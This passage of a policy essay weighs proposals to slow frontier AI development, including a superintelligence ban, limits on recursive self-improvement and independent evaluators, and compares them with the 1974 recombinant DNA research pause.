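The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December.

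A ban would remove the incentive to build the banned systems first, at least among companies that the United States can police, and nobody would have to judge how fast is too fast. But the benefits of those systems would be lost or delayed, and foreign developers could continue unless other governments agreed to similar rules. The list of precursor traits also has to be narrow enough to be workable. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw systems people already use.

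In November Casar said a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. If it applied only to AI that improves itself without human involvement, it would have much the same aim as Amodei's speed limit and could leave present models legal. Banning all use of AI to improve AI would go much further, since every leading developer now uses AI this way.

### Letting the companies set the pace

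The political writer Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but should not have so much power over the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would be requiring practices the company has already adopted. He also predicts that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is a good reason to take that prediction seriously.

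Karpf's most specific objection is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and can punish banks. Karpf also says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators who do similar work beside its employees for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply to join them. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

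The job talks between Anthropic and a member of METR's team are some evidence for this worry, and the same conflict could arise with every well-paid vacancy. In November, Amodei called for compulsory evaluators and government power to block models. That answers the objection about authority but doesn't solve the problem of pay, which a government agency would have too. Barring evaluators from joining a company for some years after they assess it would help, though it might make them harder to recruit.

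### The case against slowing down

Narayanan thinks people are reading too much into the automation of research. When AI began writing nearly all the code at many software companies, output rose moderately and the companies still needed people. He expects the same in AI research, because the work that connects one task to the next is hard to specify and people will keep doing it. Researchers who use similar models may also come to have similar ideas, so the field could discover less even as each researcher produces more. On this view, slowing down partial self-improvement would give up benefits to prevent an intelligence explosion that won't happen anyway.

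METR's estimate counts against the strongest version of Narayanan's argument, since Anthropic seems to be improving its models faster, not only producing more code. But the estimate doesn't show that people are no longer needed. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, so his argument supports allowing partial self-improvement while preventing AI from improving itself without people.

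Others accept the danger and still oppose restraint. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the February policy change, thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as first steps towards an international agreement. By 2026 he considered such an agreement implausible and concluded that racing gave most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome. He wrote this before the summer's incidents, the request from more than a thousand AI company employees for tools to pace development, and Amodei's call for a slowdown. An agreement may still be unlikely, but it is harder to call implausible when the leaders of the main American companies say they want one.

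The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China too, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying Chinese companies remote access to data centres, protecting model weights, and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If these measures work, the United States can delay somewhat without China catching up. They may also make China less willing to join the global agreement in Amodei's third step, since it would be negotiating with a country that was trying to hold it back.

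### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Biologists stopped promising research before it had harmed anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

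About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary lab practice to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the risks proved smaller than feared.

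Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. They gave up little by complying, since it covered only a few kinds of experiment and a conference was due to review it within months. The field was small, its leaders had signed the letter, and public agencies funded most of the work and could withdraw their money. Biologists also had nothing to gain from breaking the pause in secret, because their reward would have been a published paper, which would have exposed the violation.

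An AI company can profit from a forbidden experiment without telling anyone, because the reward is a better model. Private investors pay for most of the research and expect a return. The biologists also had a practical way to resume, since they already knew how to contain bacteria and could weaken them further. Hubinger, by contrast, says nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. A pause on self-improvement would therefore have no obvious end date, and each company would find it harder to keep waiting.

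The narrow scope of the 1974 pause is easier to copy. The biologists did not stop all genetic research, and AI developers could agree not to build self-improving AI while continuing most other work. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. Companies already dominated AI research when Anthropic first promised to pause.
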